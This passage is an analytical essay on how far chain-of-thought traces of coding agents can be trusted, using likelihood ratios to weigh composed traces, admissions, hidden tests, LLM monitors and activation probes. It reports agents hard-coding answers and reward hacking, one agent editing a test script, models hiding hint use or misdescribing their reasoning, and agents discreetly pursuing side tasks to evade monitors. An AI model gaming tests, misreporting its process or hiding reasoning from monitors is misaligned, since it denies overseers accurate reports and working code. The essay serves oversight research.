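The method of Anwar and colleagues rewards mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output, and D an unstated driver such as a strong "desperate" signal. A standard rule of information theory gives

I(O; Z, D | X) = I(O; Z | X) + I(O; D | X, Z)

The training rewards only the first term on the right, which is what a reader can learn about the output from the trace. The second term is what the reader would gain by also learning about the driver.

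In the version of the date example with the reasonable excuse, the agent writes that the request is unclear and that it will return the expected value for now. A reader can predict the code almost perfectly from this, so the second term is close to zero. The trace would get about as much reward as an honest account of what led the agent to take the shortcut. The reward therefore encourages the model to state what it will do, but not why.

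A driver such as desperation might still leave some sign in the trace if it also affected details of the code that the stated plan didn't determine. For example, if desperation made the code sloppier in a predictable way, wording that signalled this would earn slightly more reward, even if it didn't describe the cause truthfully.

Training a model to reach its answer through the trace has a similar gap. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls a trace complete if a reader who has the trace can predict the answer almost as well without the prompt as with it. Suppose a professor's hint gives 48 and the model writes a plausible calculation that ends in 48. A reader can predict the answer from that trace, so it can count as complete without mentioning the professor. The 90% figure for wrong hints has the same weakness, because it counts traces that contain the hinted value, whether or not they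 attribute it to the hint.

Anwar and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B ethical questions with two options and a cue that favoured option B. They then used the resampling method of Du and colleagues to look for written steps that changed the probability of the final answer. After training, 32% of traces contained at least one such step, up from 24%, though the margins of error overlap and the traces were more than twice as long. The share of answers choosing B hardly changed. The written reasoning may have gained more influence over the answers, but the model apparently remained about as susceptible to the cue. The test didn't measure whether the traces mentioned the cue.

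Counterfactual simulation training goes further by rewarding traces that help a reader predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Someone who believed the excuse in the date example would expect the agent to write a proper parser if the request were precise. If the agent still hard-coded the date, that prediction would be wrong and the trace would lose reward. This could expose causes that researchers can add to or remove from the prompt.

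A direction in the activations is harder to expose this way, because changing the prompt doesn't isolate it. Researchers would have to change the direction itself, as Anthropic did with steering, and reward the model for traces that predict the effect. The model would also need to detect the direction and describe it in words, which none of these training experiments tested.

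## How much should a calm, coherent trace count as evidence of sound reasoning?

Someone reviewing a coding agent's patch has to judge how likely it is to rest on a shortcut. They usually can't steer or retrain the model, so they have to rely on code that passes its tests and perhaps a composed trace. The trace helps only to the extent that composed traces are more common in sound runs than in compromised ones.

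### Weighing a composed trace

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence E is

LR = P(E | shortcut) / P(E | sound)

where P(E | shortcut) is how often the evidence appears in runs that took a shortcut, and P(E | sound) is how often it appears in runs that didn't. Multiplying the old odds of a shortcut by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × LR

A ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. A ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the run was sound, and a large ratio is strong evidence of a shortcut.

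Suppose 10% of passing patches rest on a shortcut, and traces look composed in 95% of sound runs and 80% of compromised ones. A composed trace multiplies the odds of a shortcut by the likelihood ratio, 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The odds fall from 1 to 9 (0.111) to 0.094, which lowers the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 8.6%.

Now suppose the reviewer also runs a hidden test, which 98% of sound patches pass but only 10% of shortcuts do. Its likelihood ratio is about 0.10. For 1,000 passing patches, these invented rates give:

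| Patches that remain | Sound | Shortcut | Chance of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passing patches | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Those with a composed trace | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| Those that also pass the hidden test | 838 | 8 | 0.9% |

A trace that isn't composed would be more informative. Only 45 sound runs and 20 compromised ones have such a trace, so the chance of a shortcut rises to 31%. On these numbers, an agitated trace is worth noticing, but a calm one is little evidence of sound reasoning.

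Multiplying the two ratios assumes that having a composed trace and passing the hidden test are independent within each group. Among the shortcuts, for example, those with composed traces must pass the hidden test as often as the rest. This could easily be false. An agent that finds a neat pattern, such as the even spacing in the list-summing task, may write an orderly explanation of it, and the hidden lists may be evenly spaced too. If 20% of the composed shortcuts passed the hidden test instead of 10%, the final figure would be 1.9%.

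The starting probability of a shortcut matters even more, and it varies widely. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on 0.7% of the 145 clear problems, but on four of the nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the shortcut rate ranged from 20.8% to 76.1% across agents. If the starting probability is 76%, a composed trace lowers it to 73%, and the hidden test lowers it to 21%.

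The 95% and 80% are guesses. If compromised runs looked composed only 10% of the time, calm text would be about as informative as the hidden test. Anthropic's phrase "in some cases" is too vague to rule this out for tone. For coherence, some evidence suggests that the ratio is close to 1. In a pilot reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), people rated the coherence of physics solutions written by AI models. They gave the same rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, and the researchers dropped the question because it carried almost no information.

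### Why an admission counts for more than silence

A trace can also contain an admission, such as "I will hard-code the expected value". Let d be the share of compromised runs whose trace contains one, and f the share of sound runs whose trace does. The two likelihood ratios are

LR(admission) = d / f

LR(silence) = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

If d is 25%, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints in Anthropic's study, and f is 0.1%, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 250 and raises the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 97%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.75 and lowers the chance only to 7.7%.

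An admission is strong evidence of a shortcut even from a model that rarely makes one, because a model that did the task properly has little reason to write that it cheated. Silence is strong evidence against a shortcut only if the model discloses nearly all of them. If it disclosed 90% of its shortcuts (d = 90%), close to the best rate in Young's hint tests, silence would lower the chance that it took one to 1.1%. A reviewer needs to know how often this model discloses this kind of shortcut. That rate can fall during training, as it did in Google's accidental experiment.

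Admissions aren't always this clear, because an honest model may write down the idea of hard-coding and then reject it. If a monitor counts every mention as an admission, f might be 5%, and a mention would raise the chance of a shortcut only to 36%. The reviewer can usually check the code to see whether the model did what it admitted, though an admitted motive is much harder to check.

### The dispute over what traces are good for

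Barez and colleagues argue that a trace doesn't explain a decision unless someone has verified it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: the written steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, they include everything causally important, and the reasoning meets the proper standards for its subject. (They are less strict about the last one, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.)

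Some failures are visible in the text. A model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without comment. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums, and when asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden shortcut of this kind can be detected only by looking inside the model, since the text may be coherent. This is a good argument against relying on composure, because reading the text more carefully wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

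They also find that researchers often trust traces too much. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, 21.7% had a method or safety argument that relied on the trace accurately describing the model's computation. The share was 40% among medical papers, though there were only 35 of those.

Barez and colleagues answer the objection that it's unfair to hold models to a higher standard when people rationalise too. They point out that in important matters we check people's accounts against documents and other direct evidence, and that training can teach a model to hide its objectives. Hint tests may overstate how common the failures are. Zaman and Srivastava found that many of the traces flagged by a hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. But a reader with a single trace still can't tell whether it's faithful.

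Monitoring can be useful even when traces are incomplete. Korbak and colleagues point out that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". A monitor can act on such a sentence even if the trace omits a great deal else.

The most favourable measurements come from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had really solved the problem. It detected 99.3% of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of genuine solutions. Detection remained at 99% for clues simple enough to use without written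 reasoning, even though the models often didn't mention using them.

With these rates, a trace that o3 cleared would lower the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 0.08%. That is far stronger evidence than the hidden test in the invented example, so reading a trace can be very informative. But o3 was judging whether the model had actually solved the problem, not the tone of its trace, and these models didn't know how to solve the problem. In one of METR's made-up illustrations, the model fails to find a solution and then attributes the number 23 to "divine inspiration".

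A coding shortcut needn't leave such a gap, because the formula for evenly spaced lists is correct for those lists and the model can explain every step of it. The study may also have made detection easier. Its clue runs used problems that the models couldn't solve, while its honest runs used problems they had solved at least once, so signs of struggle could have helped o3 tell the two apart.

OpenAI researchers studied the same question in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), which Barez and colleagues cite as evidence that traces help monitors. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) compares monitors with and without access to the reasoning, using GPT-5 traces that OpenAI provided. GPT-5 had to complete a software task while discreetly carrying out a side task, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing a package with a known vulnerability. The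 researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. On average, the monitors caught 52% of the successful side tasks without the reasoning and 80% with it.

These are the likelihood ratios for the two METR studies, with the effect of a clean verdict on a 10% starting probability:

| Monitor's task | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms | LR if flagged | LR if not flagged | 10% falls to |
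|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect use of a clue, with trace | 99.3% | 3.8% | 26 | 0.007 | 0.08% |
| Detect a side task, with trace | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 | 2.3% |
| Detect a side task, without trace | 52% | 5% | 10 | 0.51 | 5.3% |

Access to the trace clearly helped with GPT-5. It made less difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. The set of tasks was small. METR also hadn't tried to make the agents as good as possible at hiding their reasoning, so an agent that hides it better might be harder to catch.

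Anwar and colleagues describe three ways monitoring can fail. The trace may omit relevant information, the text may be too hard to understand, or the monitor may read clear text and still reach the wrong verdict. A composed trace is easy to follow, so it largely avoids the second problem. It does not protect against missing information, and it may make a wrong verdict more likely if the monitor finds the calm text persuasive.

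### Detecting misbehaviour and certifying a run

Much of the dispute arises because people use traces for two different purposes. A developer may want to find out whether a model ever takes shortcuts, while a user may want to know whether one particular patch is sound.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20 runs and discloses it 25% of the time, independently in each run. The chance that at least one trace discloses a shortcut is

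1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%

A developer who reads all 20 traces will almost certainly discover that the model cheats, and can then look for the cause. But a user with one silent trace still faces a 7.7% chance of a shortcut, if the starting chance was 10%. The same traces are excellent for detection and poor for certification. (The calculation would fail if the model had learned to stay silent about one particular shortcut, because it might then say nothing in all 20 runs.)

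Korbak and colleagues accept this limit. They write that where a model can do a task without thinking out loud, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety". Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using traces for monitoring. Both groups mostly agree that traces can expose misbehaviour, and neither treats a harmless-looking trace as proof of a sound process.

Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent cases of agents hacking other companies left significant evidence in reasoning traces and logs, which made the hacks much easier to notice. This evidence for detection is one-sided, though, because hacks that left no such evidence would be missing from the known cases. Rein recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record them, since an agent that could alter its own logs would defeat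 any monitor that reads them.

Certification would need much more. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers would have to keep traces monitorable, or train another model to translate a model's reasoning into text that people can monitor. They would also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. Models have recently become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes the second requirement harder to meet.

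### Checking the result

Held-out tests are the most direct way to find code that works only on the visible cases. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten. Their percentages for Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, can be converted into approximate counts for the 145 clear problems:

| Solutions that passed the visible tests | Number | Also passed the held-out tests |
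|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 63 | 61 (97%) |
| Hard-coded or heuristic | 7 | 3 (43%) |

Seven of these 70 solutions were shortcuts, the same 10% share as in the invented example. Among the 64 solutions that passed the held-out tests, the share fell only to 4.7%, because 3 of the 7 shortcuts also passed. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the invented test, which let through 10% of shortcuts, looks optimistic.

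All three shortcuts that passed the held-out tests were heuristics, which work on many inputs without solving the whole problem. For example, a program might search thoroughly when the input is small and return a fixed answer when it is large. The held-out tests came from the same set as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. Tests from a different source might have caught more shortcuts. Some legitimate solutions also failed the held-out tests, but each failed only one.

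When there are too few tests, changing the inputs can help reviewers catch a shortcut, sometimes without knowing the right answer. For example, appending 100 to a list should raise its sum by exactly 100. The formula for evenly spaced lists gives 20 for the list 2, 4, 6, 8 and 255 for the list 2, 4, 6, 8, 100. The rise of 235 exposes the shortcut. The change must break the even spacing, so appending 10 wouldn't work, because the formula would still give the correct sum.

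A language model can also review the code without the trace. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 saw only the problem and the final solution. On clear problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the data contained only 12 confirmed cases. People also mostly reviewed solutions that an automated method had flagged, so the error rate would probably not include a shortcut that every method missed.

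Good code doesn't guarantee a sound process. Gemini 2.5 Pro once edited the test script before its final run, even though its solution also passed the original script. Someone who checked only the solution would have found nothing wrong, but the edit is a good reason to watch that agent more closely.

### Checking the process

Rerunning the task without the loophole, such as the visible test in the date example, shows whether the behaviour depended on it. The reviewer has to know what the loophole is and run the task more than once, because agents vary between attempts. The method also can't separate all the causes of a shortcut. If Claude sums the list honestly once the time limit is relaxed, the reason could be that the "desperate" signal stayed low or that the honest solution is now fast enough.

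A reviewer can also judge the result before reading the trace, which guards against persuasive excuses like those that misled Howe and Carroll's small monitor. But knowing that a result is correct can distort how someone judges the reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues examined 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. In 24 of them, the final answer was correct but at least one step was false. In one, the model correctly answered that a violin mute lowers a resonance frequency, but based its reasoning on amplitude instead of frequency.

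Eight AI monitors looked for errors in solutions, with and without being told the correct answer. Telling them the answer raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the conclusion was wrong. When the conclusion was correct, they caught about 52% of flawed solutions without the answer and about 44% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 24 errors affected the main argument for the answer, so most of the misses were not serious. But a test bypass is similar in that an acceptable result comes from a faulty process.

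The researchers then took solutions with wrong answers and told the monitors that those answers were correct. The share flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors were told the truth. Claude Fable 5, the best monitor in the study, flagged 83% of these solutions when it wasn't told whether the answer was right, but only 19% when told that the wrong answer was right. A passing test might have a similar effect on a reviewer, although the study didn't examine this.

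It therefore makes sense to judge the code without the trace, judge the trace without the test results, and then compare the two verdicts. The original verdicts should stay on record, because monitors in the study withdrew some of their correct flags after learning the correct answer.

The choice of monitor also matters. Without the answers, Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of flawed solutions and cleared 96.1% of sound ones, so a clean verdict from it would lower a 10% chance of error to about 3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97.2% of flawed solutions, but only because it flagged nearly everything. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, so it barely changes the probability of an error.

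### Looking inside the model

Activation probes don't depend on what the model writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on activations from two versions of each model, one trained only on ordinary examples and one only on examples of reward hacking. They then tested it on versions trained on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples, and compared its results with GPT-4o's judgements of the output.

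This is a sensible test of whether the monitor works on models it hasn't seen. But the two versions used to train it differ in more than their willingness to cheat, so the monitor might partly recognise the style or subject matter of the hacking examples. Before using it to judge a patch, a reviewer would need its error rates on honest and dishonest attempts at the same task. Those rates may no longer apply if developers train a model against the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before such training is a poor guide to how well it works afterwards.

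Using emotion vectors for this purpose is so far only a proposal. Anthropic suggests tracking representations of emotions such as desperation or panic and giving the model's output extra scrutiny when they spike. It argues that desperation can arise in many situations, so one signal might cover problems that a list of specific bad behaviours would miss. Anthropic's post gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

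The same generality could produce many false alarms. The "desperate" vector rose during a long coding session when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget, which can happen in honest work. It can also reflect someone else's desperation, as in the blackmail test. Suppose 10% of runs contain a shortcut, and the vector spikes in 60% of those runs and 20% of sound ones. A spike would then raise the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 25%, which is enough to justify more tests but not to reject a patch.

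Timing is also a problem because the signal drops once the model finds a way forward, even if, as Peiris notes, that way is a reward hack. An alarm would therefore have to record the highest reading over the whole run. Longer runs have more chances of a harmless spike, so developers would probably need a different threshold for a ten-minute task than for a day-long one.
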